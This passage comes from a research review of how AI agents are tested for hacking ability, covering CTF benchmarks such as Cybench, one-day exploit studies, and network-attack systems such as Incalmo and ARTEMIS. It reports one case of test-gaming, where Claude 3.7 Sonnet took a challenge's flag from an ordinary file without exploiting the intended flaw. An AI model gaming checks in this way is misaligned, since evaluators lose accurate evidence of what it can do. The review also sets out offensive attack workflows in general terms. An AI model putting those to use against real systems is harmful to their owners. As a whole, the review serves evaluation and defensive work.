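This design is meant to solve two problems of the single agent. Each specialist has a shorter record to keep track of, and the manager decides when to switch from one kind of attack to another. In one attack on a content-management system, the cross-site scripting specialist stopped early on its first run, exploited a different flaw from the one in the CVE entry on its second, and exploited the listed one on its third. The SQL injection specialist then failed three times. The manager gave the next specialist a narrower target within the site, and that agent exploited a second listed flaw on its first try.

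The paper's title uses "zero-day" loosely. The paper defines a zero-day vulnerability as one unknown to whoever runs the system, but every flaw in its tables already had a CVE entry, published between February and May 2024. GPT-4's training data ended before those dates. The researchers did not describe the flaws to the agents, and they made sure the agents did not look them up with a search engine.

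The results changed considerably between the preprint and the version that Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) published at EACL under the same title.

| | June 2024 preprint | 2026 conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 15 in the text, 14 in the tables | 14 |
| Pass at 5 | 53% | 42% |
| Per-run success rate | 33.3% | 18% |
| Pass at 5 compared with one agent without descriptions | 2.7 times as high | 2.0 times as high |
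| Per-run rate compared with one agent without descriptions | 4.5 times as high | 4.3 times as high |

Zhu and colleagues replaced two of the flaws in the preprint's tables with two rated critical in severity. They also gave the SQL injection specialist a dedicated attack tool, which they had left out of the preprint because it would not work within OpenAI's ten-minute limit. The set of flaws is so small that changing two or three can change the score substantially. The team of agents still outperformed a single agent after the revision, but the difference in pass at 5 is about six flaws compared with three.

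The conference version gives better evidence about why the team worked. MetaGPT, a general-purpose system that also uses several agents, exploited nothing, so having several agents was not enough by itself. Replacing the specialists with a generic hacking agent cut both success rates by about half. Choosing among the specialists at random, without the planner and manager, cut the per-run rate to about a thirteenth of its original level, so coordination seems to have mattered most.

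The test still suited the agents in some ways. Nine of the 14 flaws were of a type that one of the agents specialized in, and the agents received login details where an attack required an account. They failed where a site gave no hint of which page was vulnerable. A successful exploit cost $24.40 on average, compared with an estimated $75 for a human who spent an hour and a half exploring the site.

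Two open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, exploited nothing in the same scaffold. Llama refused 31% of the time, even though the prompts presented the agents as authorised testers. OpenAI's newer reasoning model o3 did slightly worse than GPT-4, with a pass at 5 of 36% and a per-run success rate of 16%. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the documents without adapting them to the site. The documents had helped GPT-4 but hindered o3, so the result probably reflects an outdated scaffold more than a limit of o3.

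### Chris Rohlf's criticism

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher and former web application tester, published a rebuttal of each of the first two papers within weeks. *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, February 2024) objected mainly that the website paper did not compare its agents with ordinary tools. This criticism is correct, because the paper tested no programs such as sqlmap or Burp, which had long been able to find and exploit the same kinds of flaw by trying many inputs. The one-day paper did add two conventional tools, perhaps for this reason, but not sqlmap or Burp. The group therefore never showed that its agents could do more than the best existing tools for each class of flaw.

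Rohlf's main argument against the one-day paper appeared in April in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). According to Rohlf, working exploits for 11 of the flaws were already public, most were only a few lines long, and the official US vulnerability database linked to them. An agent with web search could have found and run one, which is useful automation but does not require the model to work out an attack. Rohlf thought this explained the results better than a new ability in GPT-4.

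The agent could have looked up public exploits online. Fang and colleagues list web search among its tools, and Kang told The Register that the agents could follow links in CVE descriptions. The group did not publish the agent's logs, so outsiders cannot check how often it did this. Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the CVE description of one flaw that the agent had exploited, and it failed to produce a working exploit because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain. Rohlf tested only one flaw and, unlike the group, did not give the model a target to experiment on. But the group's own results also suggest that GPT-4 could not work out exploits by itself, since the agent exploited only one of the five flaws that it identified without a description.

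The teams paper comes closest to answering Rohlf, because its agents could not look up the flaws. Four of its flaws also appear in the one-day paper, and two of these are informative. One was in a ticket-reservation system that gave a secret key to anyone who requested a particular web address. The one-day agent exploited it, but the team of agents never found the address, which the site did not mention. The other flaw let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes to a site. Both the one-day agent and the team exploited it, so GPT-4 did not need a published exploit for that flaw. GPT-4 could evidently work out some simple web attacks by itself, but an unknown part of the one-day agent's 87% score came from looking things up.

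How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Removing web search makes sense for measuring how well GPT-4 can devise an exploit, but a test of whether unpatched systems are in danger should allow it, since real attackers can search the web too. Koshy (2024) recommended Rohlf's essay on the Dailydave security mailing list, in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, but wrote two days later that what matters is the speed of exploitation compared with the speed of patching, and expected the patchers to lose. Kang's claims were partly compatible with Rohlf's. In Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024), Kang acknowledged that the agent could not do anything a human expert couldn't.

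Rohlf also pointed out that 15 flaws are a tiny part of the thousands that enter the CVE catalogue every year. The wide confidence interval and the way the researchers chose the flaws both support this objection. Some press coverage ignored the problem. Dark Reading, for example, opened its article by claiming that GPT-4 agents could exploit most public vulnerabilities affecting real systems. In an IBM interview by Gregory (2024), Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology noted that "one-day" covers flaws that closely resemble old ones as well as entirely new kinds. Yang also wondered whether the agent had worked without human help. According to the paper, the agent ran by itself and humans checked its success afterwards.

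In *CVE-Bench*, a talk about the group's next benchmark, Kang (2025) also asked whether the earlier tests were representative. Kang reported that GPT-4o could exploit only about 15% of a more systematically chosen set of flaws when given a description, and 10% without one.

Rohlf is mostly right about the difficulty of the flaws. Thirteen of the 15 were in web applications, and the severity ratings that Fang and colleagues cite do not show that the others were hard to exploit. A severity rating mainly reflects how much damage a flaw allows, and easier exploitation raises the rating, other things being equal. However, the attacks were often long. One successful run took 100 steps, 70 of them spent navigating the website. The database-timing attack required the agent to place a test order, record the details, and write and run a program based on them. These runs required persistence and competent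 use of several tools, even where the exploit was simple.

Rohlf also doubted the paper's explanations for its two failures. GPT-4 easily explained the Chinese description when he showed it to the model, and a better connection to the browser would probably have solved the navigation problem. If so, the failures came from the scaffold, and the score somewhat understates GPT-4's ability.

Finally, Rohlf objected that the group withheld its code and model outputs and offered its prompts only on request. Fang and colleagues cite a request from OpenAI and the custom among security researchers of describing a method without publishing what others would need to repeat it. Rohlf replied that the attacks were not new, that defenders should assume criminals have similar tools, and that secrecy mostly hurts defenders. OpenAI's request is a fair reason to withhold the prompts, but it does not explain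 why the group could not publish a list of the web pages the agent opened in each run. That list would have settled the argument about public exploits at little risk.

### How far later models have gone

There is now evidence that language models can exploit complex or novel flaws. In April 2024, Rohlf reasonably wrote that there was little such evidence and that the models of the time were not dangerous for cybersecurity. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan later set agents to attack QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code, through a previously unknown flaw. The agents had no existing exploit to copy, so they developed their own by reading the source code, debugging, and trial and error. They solved most of the challenges in less than an hour.

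Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. The model had to work backwards from each patch to the flaw it fixed, and without human help it built working exploits for eight of the flaws that let an attacker run code. Browsers are far harder targets than the small web applications in the Illinois experiments. Skilled people used to need much longer for such work. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, cited by Anthropic, 16 of 25 published flaws took a month or more to exploit.

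Defenders now have less time to install updates, as Kang warned they would. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Willison (2026) relays a report from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. About ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving probes for the flaw, apparently from automated systems that watch public code. Neither a finished release nor a CVE description was available yet.

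## Cybench: hacking competitions turned into a shared test

Nobody outside the Illinois group could run its tests on a new model, because the group kept its prompts and code private. Companies and governments that want to compare models need tests they can download, run and score. Old CTF puzzles work well for this because some competitions publish them with full solutions. Starting in 2023, university researchers gathered such puzzles into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way.

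InterCode-CTF, which appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, has 100 tasks from PicoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's competition for high-school students. The tasks are easy, and took the benchmark's creators an average of 3.5 minutes each. Google DeepMind ran most of them on its Gemini models in 2024. NYU CTF Bench followed at the main NeurIPS conference in 2024, with 200 tasks from CSAW, a university-level competition organised by students at New York University. One of the benchmark's first results showed the risk of testing a model on old puzzles that may be in the model's training data. Anthropic's Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 CSAW finals but earned no points in the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended.

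Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) mention that result in *Cybench* to explain why they wanted recent puzzles from several competitions. Their team of 27, all at Stanford University, posted the paper as a preprint in August 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, another machine-learning conference.

Zhang and colleagues hoped to inform policy as well as research. They cite the 2023 US executive order on AI, which named cybersecurity as a key risk and urged more work on benchmarks to measure it. They argue that governments often lack systematic information about what hacking agents can do, and that this information should guide regulation. They also wanted to explore uses in penetration testing.

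According to the Cybench paper, the UK's AISI and OpenAI were already using capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles to assess risk. Their puzzles ranged from high-school to professional level, but neither organization had made its tests public. Cybench provided a professional-level test that anyone could use.

Zhang and colleagues released the agent and the tasks, though they acknowledge that doing so might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents. They judged the added risk small because the agents of the time failed at difficult tasks and other teams had already published similar code. They also compared their agent to Metasploit, an attack tool that anyone can download and that defenders use widely.

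### Forty tasks and a measure of difficulty

Cybench has 40 tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024: HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, GlacierCTF and HKCert. They cover cryptography, web security, forensics, program exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and a miscellaneous category. Nearly half appeared after December 2023, which was after the training cutoff of all but one of the tested models. Old puzzles often no longer run, so the team wrote a solution script for every task and automatically checks that it still works.

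The agent receives a short description, some files and a Linux machine with common security tools. It scores one point if it finds the flag and zero otherwise. A zero doesn't show how close the agent came, so the researchers also split tasks into subtasks with their own questions. In one task, the target is a website that protects its login with one-time passwords. The questions ask where the login details are, where the flaw is and what kind it is, and the last asks for the flag. In an example run, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly. It named the wrong file for the flaw but still found the flag.

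This allows three scores:

- Unguided performance is the share of tasks in which the agent finds the flag without any subtasks. This is the score that people usually quote.
- Subtask-guided performance is the share of tasks in which it finds the flag after working through the earlier questions.
- Subtask performance is the average share of questions that it answers correctly, including the last one.

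The benchmark's most useful feature is its measure of difficulty. Earlier collections relied on the points organisers assign before a competition, which are a guess at how hard people will find each puzzle. Cybench uses first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve the puzzle in the original competition. The times range from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

First-solve time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. It is counted from when the competition released the puzzle, so a puzzle that every team left until later can look harder than it is. Team sizes varied between competitions, and for one competition the figure covers only the eight best teams. The fastest of many teams is also much better than a typical security worker, so a puzzle first solved in 11 minutes would probably take an ordinary professional longer.

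### An 11-minute limit that depended on the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues gave each of eight models one attempt per task, with at most 15 steps. The agent's memory held only its last three steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%). GPT-4o solved five, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-preview solved four each, and the others solved two or three each.

No model solved any of the 29 tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Of the other 11 tasks, eight were solved by at least one model.

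The 11-minute limit partly reflects how little the agents had to work with. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as CAISI was then called, later ran the same tasks with a different agent, ten attempts per task and up to 100 messages per attempt. GPT-4o and the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved a task with a first-solve time of 75 minutes, in one attempt out of ten. Claude's average success rate on a single attempt rose from 17.5% to about 25%. First-solve time still predicted which tasks the models would find hard.

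The Stanford team found similar effects when it changed its own scaffold. With three attempts per task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both solved 17.5% of the tasks using the standard agent. When the researchers gave them fuller control of the terminal, Claude's score rose to 20% and GPT-4o's fell to 10%.

The subtasks showed that models could often do parts of an attack they could not complete. o1-preview had the highest subtask score, 46.8%, but found only 10% of the flags with or without guidance. Guidance raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.5% to 17.5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 17.5% to 15%, a difference of one task out of 40.

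### The US and UK institutes adopt the test

The first major adoption of Cybench came within three months of its preprint. In autumn 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. US AISI used Cybench for its part of the cyber testing. UK AISI chose its own set of 47 puzzles, of which 15 came from CSAW, the competition behind NYU CTF Bench, and 32 were private. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that public puzzles come with data on how humans did, while models are less likely to have seen private ones in training.

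US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the upgraded model solved 32.5% of the Cybench tasks at least once in ten attempts. The best older model solved 35%. The difference is one task, well within the margin of error.

A month later, the institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way. It solved 45% of the tasks in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. It solved every task that any of the other models had solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them had. This time, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read the records of the runs and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the results might mean for real attacks.

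On UK AISI's puzzles, unlike on Cybench, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than o1. It solved 46% of the tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level and o1 solved 36%, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. There were only 13 of these tasks, so the gap may be chance. But o1's lead on Cybench came mostly from cryptography puzzles, and it would have been smaller on a suite with fewer of them.

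The institutes shared their findings with the companies before each release, but neither public summary mentions any effect on a company's plans. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote in their technical report on o1 that readers should not take the results as showing whether the model was safe or appropriate to release, and the report on Claude has the same warning. Cybench was therefore part of an official assessment, but no published decision was based on it.

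### Company system cards and saturation

Anthropic has used Cybench longer and more openly than any other developer. In the February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reported that the model had solved 15 of 34 tasks at least once, compared with 14 for its predecessor. Anthropic used the benchmark because it allowed comparison with other developers' models, but did not consider the results "load-bearing" for its threat model. Other developers have also used Cybench, including xAI, which listed a score in its 2025 model card for Grok 4.

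Other tests had a clearer role in Anthropic's procedure. Anthropic and outside experts had built their own challenges, meant to be harder and more realistic than public ones. Anthropic would have run its hardest tests if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved medium-difficulty challenges in enough categories, or if experts had judged it a significant help to unskilled attackers. The model did not do well enough on the medium challenges, so Anthropic didn't run the hardest tests.

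Cybench mattered slightly more in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. Each model solved 22 of 39 tasks. Anthropic counted these results in its totals for web attacks, cryptography and other categories, which supported its conclusion that neither model had catastrophic cyber capabilities. But the company treated network attacks as the key indicator of catastrophic risk. Its safety policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so no Cybench score could have automatically triggered a stricter safety level.

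The company kept running the benchmark on later models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and scores soon approached the maximum.

| Model | Tester | Tasks run | Average success on one attempt | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | US AISI | 40 | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | US AISI | 40 | 29.8% | 35% |
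| o1 | US AISI | 40 | 34.5% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 34 | – | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 39 | – | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 35 | 89% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 35 | 96% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 35 | 100% | 100% |

The US AISI figures come from its December 2024 report, which retested the older models alongside o1. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35%, up from 32.5% in the institute's earlier report, so results can vary even when the same institute runs the test. The "solved at least once" column also mixes different numbers of attempts, from three at Stanford to 30 for Claude Opus 4. These differences are too small to hide the overall trend. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar rise on the institute's own apprentice-level tasks, where models completed just over 10% in early 2024 and later reached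 50%.

Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task that Anthropic gave it, in all ten attempts at each. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to the US Congress, Meserole (2026) called it the first model to complete every task in Cybench. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic. But Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, because of technical constraints. The chart that shows Mythos Preview's perfect score also shows one for the older Claude Opus 4.6, at least to the nearest percentage point. By then Anthropic had found that grading errors had marked some correct answers as wrong, so earlier published scores may have been too low. The website AI World reports that Anthropic had already declared Cybench saturated in the system card for Opus 4.6.

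Zhang and colleagues intended the benchmark to stay relevant "for years to come", with new tasks added over time, but models saturated the original tasks in less than two years.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its cyber capabilities, but the Cybench score can hardly have been the reason, since Opus 4.6 had essentially the same score and was on general release. In the Mythos system card, Anthropic wrote that the benchmark was "no longer sufficiently informative" and emphasised the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software. The company was also considering whether to keep reporting CTF results.

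Government testers have also changed their tests. In their July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI reported results on a simulated company network and on ExploitBench, which NIST describes as a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The institutes replaced one academic test with another, since ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon University.

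### From a puzzle to a probability

A Cybench score does not measure how much more damage attackers could do with a model's help. In the preprint *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this by asking security experts. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, a non-profit. The experts who agreed to be named included staff from UK AISI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

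The researchers described a criminal group that uses deceptive emails to get into a large company, installs malware there, and steals data or money. They divided the scenario into six parts and asked about one, the chance that the group successfully develops and deploys the malware. Forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% without AI.

The experts then considered five Cybench tasks, in order of first-solve time, from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest one its model could solve. They were to assume that the group had already got past any safeguards on the model. Each expert made an estimate alone, discussed it with the other experts in their own group, and revised it.

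Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of early 2025 raised the chance of completing one step of an attack from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. By that measure, models such as Mythos Preview now belong in the higher range. These figures do not estimate the chance that an attack happens or succeeds overall.

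The estimates have a weak basis. Of 20 experts invited, seven gave estimates for every question, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The workshop lasted two hours, which left 15 minutes per task. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

The disagreement between the two discussion groups is more informative than the averages. On the fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while both remaining experts in the other group gave 33%. The average of the five is about 48%, but no expert gave a final estimate between 33% and 55%.

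The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. The second group thought that real malware development is messy and involves many connected problems, unlike isolated puzzles, and doubted that many criminals would know how to use a model well. Both groups had the same benchmark results and the same baseline, so they disagreed about what solving a puzzle implies about real attacks.

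First-solve time did not settle this either. One expert thought a model that could solve the two-hour task would be less useful to criminals than one that could solve the 42-minute task, because the longer task was more tedious than creative. Murray and colleagues conclude that "building more CTFs won't help" and that researchers should study how much models help people in realistic attacks.

They still praise Cybench for including a measure of difficulty, which let them connect scores to estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) develops the approach further. It uses benchmark tasks to define five levels of capability, and experts estimate each quantity in a risk model at every level. The models can contain tens of these quantities, so the method needs a great deal of expert judgement. The second group's doubts about puzzles also apply to it.

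### Whether a flag is evidence of danger

The main argument against CTF tests, made by Murray's second group, is that puzzles leave out too much of a real attack. The institutes largely agree. US AISI listed deceiving people and customising malware among the abilities its Cybench runs did not measure. UK AISI noted that it had few tasks above apprentice level and none at the level of state-backed attackers.

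Automated CTF tests also miss what a model can do with human help. When the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed some of UK AISI's tasks, the testers gave it hints. On one web task, it could not write a working exploit even after they supplied the right strategy and part of the code. On a harder task, it consistently found two of the three flaws but could not exploit the third, which involved cryptography. The automatic score for both tasks was zero, although a skilled attacker might have found the model useful on the second.

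Finding the flag also doesn't always mean that the model carried out the attack. In one of Anthropic's own challenges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble connecting to the target, searched the machine it was working on and found the flag in an ordinary file. It did not exploit the flaw that the challenge was meant to test. The grading errors that Anthropic later found in Cybench went in the opposite direction. Reading the records of runs can catch both problems, but it removes some of the convenience that makes CTF tests attractive.

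Zhang and colleagues argue that well-chosen CTF tasks can be good proxies for real hacking. Some closely simulate professional work, some of those in Cybench use real flaws from the CVE catalogue, and new competitions keep providing up-to-date tasks. This is a fair reply to the claim that CTF tasks are just games, but Cybench provides no evidence of its own that agents with higher scores are more successful at attacks outside the test.

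Anthropic offered a narrower defence in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, arguing that a model that cannot find and exploit flaws in a controlled exercise is unlikely to run an attack by itself or to help an expert much. As with Beam's CTF scores, a failure is reassuring only if the testers elicited the model's best performance, which the Stanford agent did not do with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The strongest models now score near the maximum on Cybench, so it no longer offers even this reassurance about them. It can still help to rule out serious hacking ability in much weaker models.

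## Attacks on whole networks: Incalmo and ARTEMIS

A CTF puzzle ends when the agent finds the flag, but an attack on a company network usually has to continue past the first machine, because the data worth stealing sits on machines that outsiders cannot reach directly. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated penetration testing, explains that the attacker has to break into a system at the edge of the network and use it to reach the next one.

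An exploitation agent therefore has to find the machines first, and a scan from inside the network can reveal some that a scan from outside missed. It has to recognise that a password found on one machine may open another, perhaps a hundred commands later. It also needs an accurate record of which machines it controls and how to reach them. A mistake at any point, such as a failed exploit, can prevent the agent from discovering the machines further along.

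The Vienna group tested its agent Cochise on a practice network of five servers. Two other projects from 2025 used larger networks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built test networks of up to 50 machines for their system Incalmo. A team led from Stanford ran its agent, ARTEMIS, on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines.

### Test networks modelled on real breaches

In a January 2025 preprint, *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, Singer, Jain and colleagues asked whether language models could carry out a network attack from start to finish. Five of the six researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon and the sixth, Keane Lucas, at Anthropic. He and colleagues list the work, by then much revised, under the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference.

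Like the Vienna group, they wanted to make authorised attacks cheaper so that companies could test their defences more often. They also argued that developers can't build protections without knowing what models can do, and that policymakers could use the tests to measure those abilities. They noted that government agencies and AI companies were already evaluating other cyber abilities, but that existing tests involved one machine at most.

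The preprint describes ten test networks with 25 to 50 machines each. One copies, as far as public reports allow, the layout, services and flaws of the network at Equifax, the credit bureau from which attackers stole personal data in 2017. The attacker's goal is to steal data from 48 databases. Another is inspired by the 2021 attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, and the goal is to reach the machines that control physical equipment. The rest use common company layouts or simpler arrangements from earlier research, such as a chain in which each machine holds the password to another.

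Singer and colleagues first let three models type commands on an attack machine that already had the necessary tools. No model completed an attack in five trials on each network. In the best trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stole one of 25 files. PentestGPT, with a person entering its commands, stole nothing.

To see where the models went wrong, the researchers drew an attack graph for each network. Its points are states the attacker can reach, such as control of a particular web server, and its arrows are the actions that lead from one state to another. A complete attack reaches every goal state. The graph for the Equifax copy has 246 states. Across the ten networks, the models reached at most 30% of the states, and sometimes only 1%.

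Many of their commands were irrelevant, meaning they could not have led to any state on the map. Others were relevant but wrong in the details. In the later version of the paper, the researchers examined the strongest command-line agent on the two networks where it had done best. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of its commands were irrelevant, and 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks contained errors. PentestGPT often tried to cover its tracks on the attacker's own machine.

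The agents' records also filled with clutter. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 issued 108 commands and ended with a record of 54,000 tokens. A single command had added more than 30,000 characters of file locations. PentestGPT's use of summaries is meant to address this problem, but here it gave up after six commands at most, too early for its memory to matter.

### A layer between the model and the network

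In Incalmo, the language model plans the attack but does not write the commands. It chooses among five tasks: scan a network, search a machine for useful information, move to another machine, gain higher privileges on a machine, and copy data out. The model writes its plan as a short program, so one instruction can cover a list of machines. Conventional software then carries out each task, using a library of exploits for known flaws.

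Three services support this. The first stores everything the attack has found in a database, which the model can query instead of keeping every fact in its record. The second searches that database for possible routes to a target. The third keeps a stable connection to every captured machine, because models without this support tended to repeat an unreliable exploit each time they tried to do something on a machine.

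In a run on the Equifax copy, Claude Sonnet 4 first ordered a scan, which found two vulnerable web servers. It had Incalmo take over one, which yielded nothing useful, and then the other, where a search found passwords for the databases. Sonnet 4 then ordered Incalmo to take over the databases and copy out their data, and Incalmo found a route through a web server. Copying the data from all 48 databases took 54 minutes.

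The results differ between the versions of the paper, partly because the later one uses a larger benchmark, MHBench, which has 40 networks, 30 of them generated by a program.

| | January 2025 preprint | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Test networks | 10, with 25 to 50 machines | 40, with 22 to 50 machines |
| Models using Incalmo | 6 | Claude Sonnet 4 on all 40 networks, 10 models on 10 of them |
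| Networks with at least one target taken, without Incalmo | 1 of 10 | 3 of 40 |
| Networks with at least one target taken, with Incalmo | 9 of 10 | 37 of 40 |
| Networks with every target taken, with Incalmo | 5 of 10 | 9 of 40 |

The most quoted figure, 37 out of 40, is lenient. A network counts if the agent took one target, such as a single database, in at least one of five trials, a form of pass at 5. The figure of nine also pools what the agent took over five trials, so no single run may have taken everything. Incalmo took at least one target in all five trials on 28 of the 40 networks, so it was more reliable than these caveats might suggest.

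Singer and colleagues removed parts of Incalmo to see how much the model itself contributed. When they replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrower ones, such as reading a file, none of ten models captured a single target on any of ten networks. When they hid the database and the route finder from the model, it succeeded on one to five fewer networks. They also gave the execution of the broad tasks back to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system failed on all three networks they tried when Claude carried out all five tasks, but it could succeed when Claude carried out only one, such as moving between machines.

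So the models of the time could plan an attack on a network but needed conventional software to carry it out. Having Incalmo mattered more than the choice of model. Small models with it took targets on nine of the ten networks, while larger models without it did so on two. An assessor who tested only models without such software in 2025 would have concluded that they posed almost no danger to networks, and would have underestimated the danger from anyone who had it. Running Incalmo cost no more than about $15 per experiment.

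Building the layer was a larger obstacle, at least for attacks on other networks. The preprint's version had only five exploits, and Anthropic pointed out that some of its tools had been made with the test networks in mind. None of the networks had active defenders. Incalmo also failed completely on three networks where the attacker had to scan again from the inside, apparently because the models did not account for how scan results depend on where the scan starts.

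### Anthropic's use of the networks

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that one of its researchers had worked with academic partners to develop Incalmo. It said that models could not yet succeed alone on such a network but could with the added tools. In June, Anthropic and CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security institute, published a joint summary of the study.

Anthropic later made the networks part of its formal risk assessment. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section called "Incalmo cyber ranges" among the advanced tests for the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework. Cybench appears in the same document under general cyber evaluations, so the networks had the more important role. According to CyberScoop, the card says that Sonnet 4.5 "consistently outperformed" Sonnet 4 on the networks, but the results still showed "a critical gap" in its ability to run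 an attack mostly by itself.

By January 2026, Anthropic was emphasising how much the gap had narrowed. Its *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 stole all the simulated personal data from the Equifax copy in two of five trials without Incalmo, using only a command line and standard tools. The model immediately recognised a known flaw and wrote its own exploit for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a little over a year earlier, had failed in all five of its trials. Without Incalmo, Sonnet 4.5 still made no progress on five of nine networks.

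Five trials are too few to measure the improvement precisely. A model with a 40% chance of success would fail five times in a row about 8% of the time, so luck could explain part of the difference on this one network. But Sonnet 4.5 also made progress on three other networks, and the earlier models had taken almost nothing without help. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the company's finding at length in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026), a post on his widely read blog, Schneier on Security.

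Anthropic may not have used the Incalmo networks for long. The table of contents of its February 2026 *Claude Sonnet 4.6 System Card* lists a section on network challenges but none named after Incalmo.

This is a clear case of adoption, and a stronger one than Cybench, because Anthropic used the networks for its more serious tests. By May 2025, four months after the preprint, the company was treating network attacks as the main sign of catastrophic cyber risk. The case is weaker evidence that academic work changed what the company does, because an Anthropic employee helped write the preprint. Anthropic may have joined the project because it already wanted such a test.

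### Ten professionals on a live network

Simulated networks contain only the flaws that somebody put there. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with human testers on the computer-science networks of a large research university. The team came from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI, and several members had also worked on Cybench. They posted the preprint in December 2025. A Stanford institute helped fund the work, as did an unrestricted gift from OpenAI.

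The ARTEMIS researchers argued that existing benchmarks leave out the noise and scale of real systems, and that regulators need better evidence. They also released ARTEMIS to give defenders an open alternative to commercial AI testing tools.

The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, five of which could be reached only through the university's private connection. The university scanned it for flaws every month and had strict rules about installing updates. Each participant got an account with a student's privileges. The ten professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours over at most four days.

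ARTEMIS has a supervisor that hands out tasks to helper agents, with a new prompt for each task. A separate module checks findings before the agent submits them. To run for many hours, ARTEMIS periodically summarises its progress, clears its record and resumes. The researchers tested two configurations. One used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers. Both ran for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten.

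Each valid finding earned points for severity, from one for a minor matter to eight for a critical flaw, and for technical complexity. The complexity score was the difficulty of detecting the flaw plus the difficulty of exploiting it. If the participant confirmed the flaw but did not exploit it, the formula subtracted a fifth of the exploitation difficulty instead of adding it. For example, a critical flaw rated 4 for detection and 5 for exploitation would earn 17 points if exploited (4 + 5 + 8) and 11 if only confirmed (4 − 1 + 8).

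| Place among 15 | Participant | Valid findings | Valid share of submissions | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 57% | 23.6 |
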